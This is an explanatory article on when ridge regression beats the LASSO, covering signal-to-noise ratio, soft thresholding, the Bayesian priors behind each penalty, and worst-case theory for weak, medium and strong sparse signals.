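# Ridge versus LASSO when predictability is weak or strong

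## Linear forecasts, the two penalties and what counts as a weak signal

Ridge regression and the LASSO both fit linear forecasts with many predictors by adding a penalty on large coefficients to ordinary least squares. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks all of them but drops none. The LASSO (short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") penalises the sum of the absolute values, which also shrinks the coefficients but sets some to exactly zero, removing those predictors from the forecast. Which method has the smaller forecast error depends on how much of the outcome the predictors can explain, how many of them help explain it, and how many observations there are.

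### Why least squares overfits

Consider a forecaster with n = 500 past observations of some outcome y and p = 300 candidate predictors of it. The linear model is

yᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + βₚxᵢₚ + εᵢ

where i runs over the observations, the βs are the unknown true coefficients, and ε is noise with variance σ² that no predictor can account for. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the outcome and all the predictors have mean zero and that each predictor has variance one. Write k for the number of coefficients that differ from zero.

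Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the sample. This works well when the number of observations, n, is many times the number of predictors, p. Otherwise the fit becomes misleading. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an outcome that is pure noise, unrelated to any predictor. The share of its variance that least squares appears to explain is typically about p/n. That is about 5% when p is a twentieth of n, about 50% when p is half of n, and 100% when p = n. With 300 predictors and 500 observations, least squares would appear to explain about 60% of the variance.

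Least squares estimates each coefficient with some sampling error, which carries over into forecasts on new data. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each adds about σ²/n to the expected squared forecast error, so p of them add σ²p/n. Chance correlations among the predictors within the sample inflate the total to roughly σ²p/(n − p). For the forecaster above, that is 1.5σ² on top of the unavoidable noise of σ². Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove for large samples that this added error depends neither on the true coefficients nor on how the predictors correlate in the population, and that it grows without bound as p approaches n. Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample perfectly, and least squares alone cannot choose among them.

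### The two penalties

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

and the LASSO chooses those that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

The penalty size is λ ≥ 0. At λ = 0 both methods are plain least squares. As λ grows, both pull the coefficients toward zero, which makes them more biased but less sensitive to noise in the sample. The LASSO sets every coefficient to zero once λ is large enough, whereas ridge regression does so only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. Both methods then give the zero forecast, which ignores the predictors and always predicts zero, the mean of the centred outcome. Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation, which compares how well candidate values forecast held-out parts of the sample.

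LASSO sets some coefficients to exactly zero because of the shape of its penalty. Ridge regression's squared penalty barely rises when a coefficient first moves away from zero, because the square of a small number is much smaller, so ridge always keeps some small coefficient. LASSO's absolute-value penalty rises by λ per unit from the start, so a predictor stays out unless first moving its coefficient away from zero reduces the sum of squared errors faster than the penalty rises.

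A predictor's units affect how heavily both methods penalize it. Recording a predictor in grams instead of kilograms divides its coefficient by a thousand and nearly exempts it from the penalty. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, a guide to software for these methods, therefore describe scaling all predictors to equal variance as the usual practice. The guide also covers the elastic net, which applies both penalties at once. Authors scale λ differently (some divide it by n, some by √n), so a penalty value from one paper may need converting before it is used in another.

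Ridge regression is the older method. Arthur Hoerl suggested it in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, developed its theory. They were concerned less with the number of predictors than with the correlation among them, which in data from chemical and engineering processes produced least-squares coefficients that were far too large and made no physical sense. They added a positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix X′X that least squares inverts, which gives the estimate (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y, the solution of the ridge problem above. They then proved that some positive λ always gives a smaller expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. As λ rises from zero, the variance starts to fall at once while the squared bias is initially flat, so a small enough penalty reduces the total error. However, the λ that works depends on the unknown coefficients.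 The theorem also compares ridge regression only with least squares, which can forecast very poorly, so it does not show whether ridge regression improves on the zero forecast.

In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) wanted a method as stable as ridge regression that would also produce a short, readable list of predictors. The standard approach, searching for the best subset, could choose a completely different list after small changes in the data. In Tibshirani's simulations, ridge regression did better when all the predictors mattered equally and the LASSO did better when only one mattered, a pattern that later work has tried to explain. Both designs had 20 observations and eight moderately correlated predictors. When all eight true coefficients were 0.85, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge regression, 5.30 for the LASSO and 6.50 for least squares.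 When one coefficient was 5 and the rest were zero, it was 0.89 for the LASSO, 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge regression. The second design also had a much stronger signal overall, so these results do not show whether the number of useful predictors or their strength made the difference.

### Measuring predictability

The usual measure of overall signal strength is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. An equivalent measure is the population R-squared, the share of the outcome's variance that the true coefficients would explain, which equals SNR/(1 + SNR). An SNR of 1 means a population R-squared of 50%, and an SNR of 0.25 means 20%. For small values, the two measures are nearly equal.

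Nobody knows the true coefficients, so the figure that counts in practice is the out-of-sample R-squared:

1 − (sum of squared forecast errors on new data) / (sum of squared errors of the benchmark on the same data).

When the benchmark is the zero forecast, the denominator of R² is the sum of the squared outcomes. A positive R² means that using the predictors gave a more accurate forecast than zero, and a negative R² means that forecasting zero would have been more accurate.

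Suppose that in the example with 500 observations and 300 predictors the population R-squared is 5%. Least squares would then have an in-sample R-squared of about 62%, and an R-squared of roughly −140% on new data. The adjusted R-squared, which Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend as a correction for overfitting, multiplies the unexplained share by n/(n − p) and would be near 5%. That is a fair estimate of how much the true coefficients explain, but it does not measure how badly the estimated coefficients will forecast. Hastie and colleagues show that, in large samples, least squares beats the zero forecast exactly when p/n is smaller than the population R-squared. With a population R-squared of 5% and 500 observations, this requires fewer than 25 predictors.

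A large enough λ reproduces the zero forecast, so ridge regression and the LASSO need never do worse than that forecast if the forecaster could pick the ideal λ. Even then, some shortfall from the population R-squared is unavoidable. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) illustrates this with a simulation of 200 observations and 100 predictors, five of them useful. At an SNR of 1, a tuned LASSO explained about 45% of the variance on new data, close to the ceiling of 50%. At an SNR of 0.25, it explained about 10%, half the ceiling of 20%.

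Earlier simulations of subset selection used SNRs from about 2 to 10, which correspond to a population R-squared between 67% and 91%. In the three statisticians' experience, even 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% may be more typical, while a forecast that explained 2% of the variation in financial returns would count as huge and could be very profitable. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, collected the R-squared values printed in the 2022 volumes of five leading economics journals (8,129 values from 411 papers) and three finance journals (12,198 values from 380 papers). A quarter of the economics values are below 9.7%, and a quarter of the finance values are below 5.8%.

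The count is a rough guide to forecasting problems. Shen and Xiu point out that journals probably favour papers with higher R-squared values, so true predictability may be even weaker. Many of these regressions also estimate an effect rather than forecast, and an in-sample R-squared overstates the predictive power of any model with many predictors.

### Low R-squared and weak predictors

R-squared measures the combined strength of all the predictors, but whether a method can tell the useful predictors from the useless ones depends on how strong each predictor is individually. People often use "weak signal" for both a low R-squared and individually weak predictors, though either can occur without the other.

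A short calculation connects them. Let k predictors have the same true coefficient b, and let the predictors be uncorrelated. The predictable part of the outcome then has variance kb², so SNR = kb²/σ² and b = σ√(SNR/k). Least squares estimates a coefficient with a standard error of about σ/√n. The per-coefficient strength z is the true coefficient divided by this standard error:

z = √(n × SNR / k).

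At a population R-squared of 5%, the SNR is 0.053, so n × SNR is 26.3 with 500 observations. If one predictor carries the whole signal, its z is 5.1. If 60 predictors share the signal equally, each has a z of 0.66, and if all 300 do, each has a z of 0.30. The same calculation gives the following strengths for other values of R-squared, again with n = 500.

| Population R-squared | SNR | z if 1 predictor carries the signal | z if 60 share it | z if 300 share it |
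|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 1 | 22.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Among a few hundred useless predictors, the largest estimated coefficient will typically lie about three standard errors from zero. A true coefficient with z = 5.1 stands out from these in nearly every sample, but one with z = 0.66 does not. The weaker coefficient's estimate has the wrong sign in about a quarter of samples, and of 60 such predictors, fewer than one on average would have an estimate beyond three standard errors. The outcome is equally predictable in both cases, but a method that selects predictors can reliably find the relevant ones only in the first. The 60 weak predictors may still be useful to a forecast that keeps them all.

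The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which overall predictability is strong but each predictor is weak. A population R-squared of 50% is high for most observational data, but if 300 predictors share it, each has a z of only 1.3. Tibshirani's first design was of this kind. Its SNR of about 1.8 means a population R-squared of 64%, but with eight equal coefficients, 20 observations and a noise standard deviation of 3, each predictor had a z of at most 1.3, and the LASSO did much worse than ridge regression. The single coefficient in the other design had a z of about 11.

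More data helps only slowly, because z grows with the square root of n. For each of 60 equally strong predictors to reach a z of 2 at an R-squared of 5%, the forecaster would need about 4,600 observations instead of 500.

The formula is an idealisation. Real coefficients differ in size, so a data set can have a few predictors with a large z and many with a tiny one. Correlation among predictors raises the standard errors and lowers z. Even if the predictors are uncorrelated in the population, a least-squares regression on all 300 at once has standard errors about 1.6 times σ/√n, which would lower a z of 0.66 to 0.42.

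Strength also differs from sparsity. A problem is sparse if few of the p coefficients are nonzero and dense if many are. Ahrens and colleagues cite the well-known "bet on sparsity" advice to use a method that suits sparse problems, because no method does well in dense ones. They add that, according to later theory, nothing beats predicting the mean in a dense problem if p grows much faster than n, but if p and n stay in proportion, ridge regression tends to do better in a dense problem than methods that rely on sparsity.

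Sparse signals can be weak, although textbook examples often make them strong because, for a fixed R-squared, fewer useful predictors means stronger ones. Shen and Xiu simulate data with the dimensions used above, 500 observations and 300 predictors, at a population R-squared of 5%. Their sparser design has about 60 nonzero coefficients, with a typical z of roughly 0.66, and their denser design has about 240, with a typical z of roughly 0.33. Four out of five predictors are useless in the sparser design, and the useful ones are still too weak to pick out.

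## The arithmetic of one coefficient: shrinking versus thresholding

Suppose that the predictors are exactly uncorrelated in the sample. Least squares then estimates each coefficient from its own predictor alone. Both penalties are sums with one term per coefficient, so ridge regression and the LASSO adjust each of these estimates separately. Dividing an estimate by its standard error, σ/√n, puts it in the form

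x = z + e

where z is the per-coefficient strength from the previous section and e is noise with mean zero and variance one, which the calculations below take to be normal. The forecaster sees x and has to guess z.

The estimated coefficients add σ²p/n times the average squared error of these guesses to the forecast error. The least squares guess is x itself, which has an average error of 1. The zero forecast's guess is 0, which has an average error of A, the mean of z² over all p coefficients. The squared strengths add up to n × SNR, so A = n × SNR/p. With 500 observations, 300 predictors and a population R-squared of 5%, A is 0.088, so the average error of least squares is about eleven times that of guessing zero.

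### Ridge regression multiplies

With uncorrelated predictors, ridge regression multiplies every estimate by the same constant c = n/(n + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. Its error on one coefficient is cx − z = ce − (1 − c)z. The noise e has mean zero and variance one, so the expected square is c² + (1 − c)²z². The term c² is noise that gets through, and (1 − c)²z² is bias from shrinking a true effect. Averaged over all coefficients, the risk (the expected squared error) is

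c² + (1 − c)²A.

The derivative of the risk with respect to c is 2c − 2(1 − c)A, which is zero at c = A/(1 + A), corresponding to a penalty of λ = n/A. Substituting this c gives a risk of A/(1 + A), which is smaller than both the least-squares risk of 1 and the zero-forecast risk of A for every A > 0.

The improvement over the zero forecast is A²/(1 + A), which is small when A is small. The out-of-sample R-squared of the best ridge regression equals the population R-squared multiplied by A/(1 + A). With 500 observations and 300 predictors, this is about 31% when the population R-squared is 50%, but only about 0.4% when it is 5%. These figures are slightly too high, because real predictors always have some chance correlation in a sample.

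Ridge regression also needs a good c to achieve even this. It beats the zero forecast only if c is below 2A/(1 + A). If A is 0.04, the best c is 0.038, and keeping 10% of each estimate (c = 0.1) does worse than forecasting zero.

### The LASSO subtracts

The LASSO moves x toward zero by a fixed amount t and sets it to zero if that would take it past zero. This is called soft thresholding, and t = λ/(2σ√n) in the notation used above. With t = 2, an x of 3 becomes 1 and an x of −1.5 becomes 0.

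When the true z is zero, every estimate that survives the threshold is an error of size |e| − t. The risk is therefore twice the integral of (e − t)² over the normal density φ from t upwards. Expanding the square and integrating term by term gives

2[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)]

where Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −t. The result is 1 at t = 0, where the LASSO is just least squares, 0.15 at t = 1, 0.012 at t = 2 and 0.0004 at t = 3. A threshold of 2 thus removes about 99% of the error that least squares makes on a useless predictor.

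For a coefficient that is not zero, Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, give the exact risk. Write K = Φ(z − t) + Φ(−z − t) for the probability that the estimate survives. The risk is then

(1 + t²)K − (t + z)φ(t − z) − (t − z)φ(t + z) + z²(1 − K).

The LASSO nearly always sets a very weak coefficient to zero, which gives an expected squared error of about z². It nearly always keeps a very strong one, with an expected squared error of 1 + t². The 1 is sampling noise, and the t² comes from subtracting t from an estimate that needed no correction. The LASSO's expected squared error on a strong coefficient is therefore bounded, whereas ridge regression's bias term, (1 − c)²z², grows without bound as z increases.

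### Three cases

The table gives the average risk per coefficient for three sets of coefficients, calculated from these formulas. Risks are scaled so that least squares has a risk of 1.

| Case | Zero forecast | Best ridge | LASSO, threshold 2 | LASSO, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and dense: all coefficients at z = 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.0385 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Strong and sparse: 5% at z = 4, the rest zero | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
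| Weak and sparse: 5% at z = 0.5, the rest zero | 0.0125 | 0.0123 | 0.023 | 0.0125 |

With 500 observations and 300 predictors, the population R-squared is about 2.3% in the weak and dense case, 32% in the strong and sparse case and 0.7% in the weak and sparse case.

In the strong and sparse case, the LASSO with its best threshold, about 1.4, would reach an out-of-sample R-squared of about 24%, against 14% for the best ridge regression. Ridge regression has to apply the same c to every coefficient. Its best choice, 0.44, lets through a fifth of the noise variance on the 285 useless predictors and still cuts the 15 useful coefficients by more than half. The LASSO's threshold of 1.4 drops only a few in a thousand of the strong coefficients, but it keeps about 16% of the useless ones, so roughly 46 of the 61 predictors in the model are useless. They do little harm, because the threshold shrinks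 their coefficients almost to zero.

The LASSO has no advantage in the weak and dense case, where no coefficient is zero. With a threshold of 2, it does worse than the zero forecast. Raising the threshold brings its risk down toward 0.040, the risk of the zero forecast, but the LASSO beats that forecast only when the threshold exceeds about 5.7. Fewer than one estimate in ten million survives a threshold that high, so the best LASSO is in practice the zero forecast.

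The weak and sparse case is the most informative because 95% of the coefficients are exactly zero, the structure the LASSO is meant to exploit. Yet with a threshold of 2, the LASSO has nearly twice the risk of the zero forecast, and even with the best threshold it can only match the zero forecast. Ridge regression beats the zero forecast, but by barely more than 1%, which would add about a hundredth of a percentage point to the out-of-sample R-squared.

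### Why a threshold keeps the wrong predictors

The LASSO keeps or drops a predictor based on the size of its estimate. That works when large estimates mostly come from large coefficients. They do not in the weak and sparse case, where 15 of 300 predictors have z = 0.5 and the other 285 have z = 0. A useful predictor has a 7.3% chance of an estimate above 2 in absolute value, and a useless one has a 4.6% chance. On average, the threshold therefore keeps about 1 useful predictor and 13 useless ones. Keeping them raises the average risk by about 0.0110 through the useless coefficients and lowers it by less than 0.0002 through the useful ones.

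A higher threshold does not solve the problem when coefficients are weak. At t = 3 the LASSO keeps fewer than one predictor per sample on average, and about nine in ten of those it keeps are useless. A higher threshold works well when coefficients are strong. At z = 4, raising it from 2 to 3 increases the useful share of the predictors kept from just over half to about 94%.

Ridge regression avoids this problem because it works without identifying which predictors are useful. Starting from the zero forecast, a small c changes the average risk by about −2cA + c². The reduction is proportional to c and the increase to c², so a small enough c always helps. Each estimate contains a little information about its own coefficient, and ridge regression gains a little from each, whereas the LASSO discards most of them and puts nearly all its weight on the few with the largest noise.

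The LASSO outperforms ridge regression once the useful coefficients are strong enough. If 5% of the coefficients are useful and share the same z, and the forecaster uses the ideal penalty for each method, the two methods perform equally well at a z of about 1.65. With 15 useful predictors out of 300, and 500 observations, that z corresponds to a population R-squared of about 7.5%.

These comparisons assume ideal penalties, and a poor one can reverse them. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a formula for a LASSO penalty large enough to exclude all the useless predictors in about 95% of samples. With 300 predictors and their recommended settings, this penalty amounts to a threshold of about 4.1. In the strong and sparse case, it would drop more than half of the coefficients at z = 4 and shrink the others severely. The risk would be 0.69, far worse than the best ridge regression's 0.44 and not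 much better than the zero forecast's.

### Total strength and how it is spread

The ridge risk, c² + (1 − c)²A, depends on the coefficients only through A. A forecaster who knows n, p and the SNR can therefore calculate the best ridge penalty and its risk without knowing whether the signal comes from one predictor or all of them.

The LASSO's risk depends heavily on how the strength is spread across coefficients. In the strong and sparse case, where A is 0.8, spreading the same total strength evenly over all the coefficients gives each a z of 0.89. The best ridge risk stays at 0.44, but the best LASSO risk rises from 0.20 to 0.62. A lemma in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) shows that, for two coefficients whose squares have a fixed sum, the combined risk of soft thresholding at any given threshold is highest when the two are equal. Making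 the coefficients more equal without changing their total strength therefore raises the LASSO's risk.

A alone therefore cannot determine which method is better. If A is high, the LASSO may be much better or much worse than ridge regression, depending on the spread. If A is very low, a sparse signal is strong enough for the LASSO only when it is concentrated in a tiny fraction of the predictors, and even that may not be enough. With A at 0.0125 and 300 predictors, the squared strengths add up to 3.75. A single predictor carrying all of this would have a z of only 1.9, while the largest of the 299 noise estimates would typically be around 3.

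### The Bayesian reading

Each method also corresponds to a prior belief about the coefficients. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior distribution for z and, after seeing x, combines it with the likelihood to get a posterior distribution.

With a normal prior of mean zero and variance A, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−(x − z)²/2) × exp(−z²/(2A)). This is a normal curve centred on xA/(1 + A), which is the best ridge adjustment. With a Laplace prior, the prior density is proportional to exp(−t|z|) and has a sharp peak at zero. The most probable value of z after seeing x then minimises (x − z)²/2 + t|z|, and the solution is soft thresholding at t. Tibshirani pointed out this connection in the original LASSO paper. He also noted that the Laplace density puts more mass than the normal both near zero and in the tails, which fits the LASSO's tendency to give estimates that are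 either large or zero.

A normal posterior is symmetric, so the ridge estimate is its mean as well as its mode, and therefore the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The LASSO estimate is only the mode of its posterior, and the mean under a Laplace prior is never exactly zero unless x is. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) describes the mean or median as the more natural Bayesian estimate, and notes that the fully Bayesian LASSO, which Park and Casella introduced in 2008, does not select variables.

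The gap between the posterior mode and mean is large when signals are weak. A Laplace prior has variance 2/t², so matching the weak and dense case, where A is 0.04, requires a t of about 7.1. With that prior and x = 1, the posterior mean is about 0.04, almost the same as the ridge estimate, but the mode is zero, as it is for any x between −7.1 and 7.1. Weak signals alone therefore do not make the Laplace prior a bad one, because the loss comes from using the posterior mode as the estimate.

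Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, call the full posterior behind the LASSO "a useless object" in sparse problems. The LASSO has a single penalty t, which must be large to push the useless coefficients to zero, but a large t also shrinks the useful ones. They prefer a prior that models separately which coefficients are nonzero and how large those are. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) restates one of their results for the case in which every coefficient is zero. The LASSO's posterior then stays at a squared distance of order p/t² from the truth, whereas the best achievable order is log p. The LASSO estimate can be close to zero while the posterior around it remains far too wide, so the posterior overstates the uncertainty.

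Using the LASSO does not commit anyone to believing that the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (Starck, Donoho and colleagues, 2013) makes this point in reply to cosmologists who objected to absolute-value penalties because the cosmic microwave background is not Laplace-distributed. Under suitable conditions the penalty recovers an exactly sparse signal, even though a Laplace prior gives exact zeros no probability. The risk calculations above support this view. They treat the coefficients as fixed numbers, and the LASSO's performance depends on their values, whether or not they look like draws from a Laplace distribution.

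### The ideal adjustment

Abadie and Kasy use the same idea to explain which method wins. For any set of true coefficients, the ideal adjustment replaces an estimate x with the average z among coefficients whose estimate is x. They prove that the risk of any other rule equals the risk of this ideal plus the average squared gap between the two rules. No forecaster can compute the ideal without knowing the distribution of the coefficients, but ridge regression and the LASSO can be seen as attempts to approximate it.

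Suppose that useful coefficients are equally likely to be positive or negative. In the weak and sparse case, the ideal coefficient for an estimate of x = 3 is about 0.045. The best ridge regression gives 0.037, and the LASSO with a threshold of 2 gives 1.0. In the strong and sparse case, the ideal coefficient is 0.002 at x = 1 and 2.4 at x = 3. The best ridge regression gives 0.44 and 1.3, which is too large at x = 1 and too small at x = 3. The LASSO with its best threshold gives 0 and 1.6, which are both closer to the ideal.

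Abadie and Kasy then compare the rules over a wide range of cases in which a share of the coefficients is zero and the rest follow a normal distribution. They include a third rule, pretesting or hard thresholding, which keeps an estimate unchanged if it passes a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Ridge regression tends to do best when few or no coefficients are truly zero. When many are, ridge still does best if the nonzero coefficients cluster near zero, pretesting does well if they lie far from it, and the LASSO does best in between. The LASSO is also the most robust of the three, since it rarely does very badly. The ideal adjustment never sets an estimate to exactly zero in these cases, however many true zeros there are.

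They also applied the three rules to estimates from earlier economic studies and compared estimated risks. Ridge regression did best for the effects of places on children's later earnings, where they saw no sign of sparsity. Pretesting did best for the reactions of arms makers' share prices to changes in conflicts, where many effects were close to zero and a minority were far from it. The LASSO did best for an equation predicting wages. These risks were estimated from the data at hand, so the comparisons illustrate the pattern but do not test forecasts on new observations.

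### Tibshirani's three scenarios

Tibshirani summarized the 1996 simulations in three scenarios. With a few large effects, best subset selection did slightly better than the LASSO, which beat ridge regression. With a small to moderate number of moderate effects, the LASSO did best. With many small effects, ridge regression did best, followed by the LASSO and then best subset selection. The first and last scenarios are the two designs described in the previous section.

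Calculating the risk for one coefficient reproduces the ranking of the methods at both extremes. With uncorrelated predictors, subset selection is hard thresholding. In the strong and sparse case, its best risk is about 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the LASSO and 0.44 for ridge regression, because it does not shrink the coefficients it keeps. When the same total strength is spread over all the coefficients, ridge regression has a lower risk than the LASSO, 0.44 compared with 0.62.

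The middle scenario was simulated with 20 observations and eight predictors, three of which had nonzero coefficients (3, 1.5 and 2). The LASSO's median error was between 1.93 and 2.43, depending on how it chose the penalty, compared with 2.44 for subset selection, 2.79 for least squares and 3.21 for ridge regression. Ridge regression came last here, although Tibshirani's summary ranks it second in this scenario, ahead of subset selection. In a larger design, with 100 observations and 20 useful predictors out of 40, the errors were close, at 57.4 for ridge regression and 64.9 for the best version of the LASSO. Half of the coefficients were zero, but the LASSO could not reliably separate the useful predictors from the rest because each useful predictor had a z of at most about 1.3.

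None of these designs had a low SNR (the range was 1.8 to 9), and none covered the weak and sparse case, where there are only a few small effects.

Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, held the sparse signal fixed and raised the noise. In one simulation, 62 of 500 coefficients were equal to 1.5 and the rest were zero, and every method used its ideal penalty. Hard thresholding had the smallest error when the noise was low, soft thresholding when it was higher, and ridge-type shrinkage when it was higher still. The order was the same with 5,000 coefficients. They argue that variance makes up most of the error when the signal is weak, and that multiplying every estimate by a small constant controls the variance and adds less bias than thresholding does.

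## Worst-case theory: the best penalty at low, medium and high signal strength

The previous section compared the methods at fixed values of the true coefficients. A forecaster does not know these values, so theorists often judge a method by its largest expected error over a set of possible coefficients. The minimax risk is the smallest value of this worst-case error that any method can achieve. For decades the usual set contained every coefficient vector with at most k nonzero entries, and by that standard the LASSO looks close to optimal.

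### The classical guarantee

Suppose that at most k of the p coefficients are nonzero and that nothing limits their size. When k/p is small, the minimax risk for the total squared error in the coefficients is approximately

2σ²k log(p/k)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. If the predictors are uncorrelated, this is also what estimation adds to the expected squared forecast error. With 15 useful predictors out of 300 and 500 observations it comes to 0.18σ², against 0.6σ² for least squares. Ridge regression does no better than least squares here, because its bias has no upper limit unless c = 1, which is least squares.

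Soft thresholding reaches the bound with a threshold of t = √(2 log(p/k)). In units of σ²/n, each useful coefficient adds at most 1 + t² to the expected squared error, and each useless one adds less than exp(−t²/2), which equals k/p at this threshold. The useless coefficients together therefore add less than k, so the total is at most 2k log(p/k) + 2k. As p/k grows, the 2k shrinks relative to the main term, 2k log(p/k), but slowly. With one useful predictor in 20, it is still a third of the main term.

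No method can do better when the predictors are split into k blocks of p/k each, with one nonzero coefficient at a random place in every block and its z slightly smaller than √(2 log(p/k)). That threshold is about the size of the largest noise estimate in a block, so no method can tell from the data which predictor is useful, and any method loses nearly all of z² in each block.

Donoho and Johnstone established the constant 2 for predictors that are exactly uncorrelated in the sample. For other predictors, statisticians long knew the risk only up to an unspecified constant. Guo, Ghosh and colleagues proved in *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024) that the constant is also 2 when the predictors are independent normal draws and k log(p/k) is small relative to n. The proof was difficult because the error can be very large in the rare samples where some predictors are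 nearly collinear. Their proof uses best subset selection (least squares on the best-fitting k predictors) in those samples and the LASSO in all others.

### The worst case is a strong signal

The classical formula does not contain z because it puts no limit on the size of the coefficients, so the worst case occurs at whatever signal strength makes the problem hardest. The block argument gives a strength near √(2 log(p/k)). With 15 useful predictors out of 300, each useful predictor then has a z of about 2.4, and the population R-squared is about 15%.

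Below that R-squared, the guarantee is worse than the error from simply forecasting zero. The zero forecast's added error is SNR × σ², which is less than 0.18σ² whenever the SNR is below 0.18. The gap is wider in the design from Shen and Xiu described earlier, with about 60 useful predictors out of 300 and a population R-squared of 5%. There the classical guarantee is 0.39σ² and the zero forecast's added error is only 0.053σ², so the theorem that the LASSO is optimal, though true, has no bearing on the forecaster's problem.

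*Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, by Ghosh, Guo, Weng and Maleki, starts from this mismatch. Best subset selection and the LASSO were optimal in theory, yet ridge regression beat both in simulations with a low signal-to-noise ratio. The mismatch comes from the set of possible truths over which the worst case is taken, rather than from loose constants. Some constants were loose. An earlier bound for the LASSO that the 2024 note reproduces has the right dependence on n, p and k, but its constant is at least 4,400 instead of 2, which is far too coarse to rank methods. However, the mismatch remains even with the sharp constant of 2, because that formula still ignores signal strength.

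### Limiting the signal strength

One repair is to fix the total signal strength and drop the sparsity assumption. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, considered all coefficient vectors with a given sum of squares, sparse or dense, and showed that ridge regression is then minimax in large samples at every signal strength. Rotating a set of independent normal predictors leaves the problem unchanged, so the worst case equals the average over all directions of the coefficient vector. In high dimensions, a vector with a random direction looks almost like a list of independent normal draws, for which ridge regression is the best possible method. If p grows much faster than n, even ridge regression cannot improve on the zero forecast in the worst case over this set.

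Dicker's risk formula also accounts for the chance correlations that the previous section left out. With 500 observations and 300 predictors, the best ridge regression has an out-of-sample R-squared of about 27% when the population R-squared is 50%, instead of the 31% calculated earlier. When the population R-squared is 5%, the out-of-sample R-squared is still about 0.4%.

In 2022, Guo and colleagues kept the sparsity limit and added a limit on strength. They considered coefficient lists with at most k nonzero entries whose squared strengths sum to at most kz², so z now limits the typical strength of a useful predictor. They assumed exactly uncorrelated predictors, and Ghosh and colleagues extended the analysis to regression on randomly drawn predictors.

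To a first approximation, no method improves on the zero forecast by more than a vanishing fraction if z is much smaller than √(log(p/k)). If z is much larger, the classical formula applies again, because the hardest signal strength now lies under the cap. This approximation does not distinguish ridge regression from the zero forecast, or the LASSO from best subset selection, so both papers also derive the next term in the risk. The formulas below give the average risk per coefficient, scaled so that least squares has a risk of 1. A is again the risk of the zero forecast, which here equals (k/p)z².

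### Low signal: z close to zero

When z tends to zero, the minimax risk is approximately

A − A².

The best ridge risk, A/(1 + A), agrees with this up to terms of order A³, so ridge regression is minimax optimal even though almost all the coefficients are zero. Ghosh and colleagues assume only that k/p and k/n tend to zero, so the result covers problems with far more predictors than observations. Ridge regression has the same risk when the coefficients are dense and have the same total strength. When the useful predictors are this weak, knowing that the true coefficients are sparse does not reduce the risk at this level of accuracy.

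Soft thresholding with its best threshold has a worst-case risk of about

A − exp(−(log(p/k))²/(2z²)).

The exponential term reflects how rarely thresholding can help. A large estimate is evidence that a coefficient is useful, but useless coefficients are p/k times as common, and the evidence outweighs this imbalance only when the estimate reaches about log(p/k)/z standard errors. Thresholding gains from estimates beyond that point, which almost never occur. Hard thresholding does no better than the zero forecast, because its best threshold is infinite.

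If one predictor in a hundred is useful and z = 0.5, the zero forecast has a risk of A = 0.0025. Based on the leading terms of these formulas, ridge regression lowers this risk by about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the best soft threshold, at around nine standard errors, lowers it by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. No method can do better than ridge regression here, but its gain is only 0.25% of the signal. If the population R-squared were 5%, its out-of-sample R-squared would be about 0.01%.

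A direct calculation confirms that little can be gained. Suppose a forecaster knows that a share k/p of the coefficients equal z or −z, with equal probability, and that the rest are zero. The ideal adjustment then turns an estimate x into about (k/p)z exp(−z²/2) sinh(zx), where sinh(v) = (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/2. The average square of this adjusted estimate is the improvement over the zero forecast, (k/p)²z² sinh(z²). For small z this is about A², the gain from ridge regression. At z = 0.5, ridge regression achieves about 99% of the ideal improvement.

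### Medium signal: z large, but well below √(log(p/k))

The ideal gain takes off as z rises, because sinh(z²) grows exponentially. Both papers prove that for medium signals no method can have a worst-case risk below about

A − ½(k/p)²z² exp(z²).

Ridge regression's gain is still only about A² = (k/p)²z⁴, which becomes a negligible part of the possible gain as z grows. A mixed rule does much better: it first applies soft thresholding and then multiplies what is left by a constant. Its worst-case risk is about

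A − 0.8(k/p)²z exp(z²),

which misses the lower bound by a factor of about 0.6z in the second term. Since that term grows exponentially in z², both papers call the rule nearly optimal.

The recommended threshold is 2z because most of the possible gain comes from estimates of about twice the true strength. This is because the ideal adjustment rises steeply with the size of the estimate, while large estimates become rarer. Thresholding discards the smaller estimates, which are mostly noise. The surviving estimates need further shrinkage because, even at 2z, most of them belong to useless predictors.

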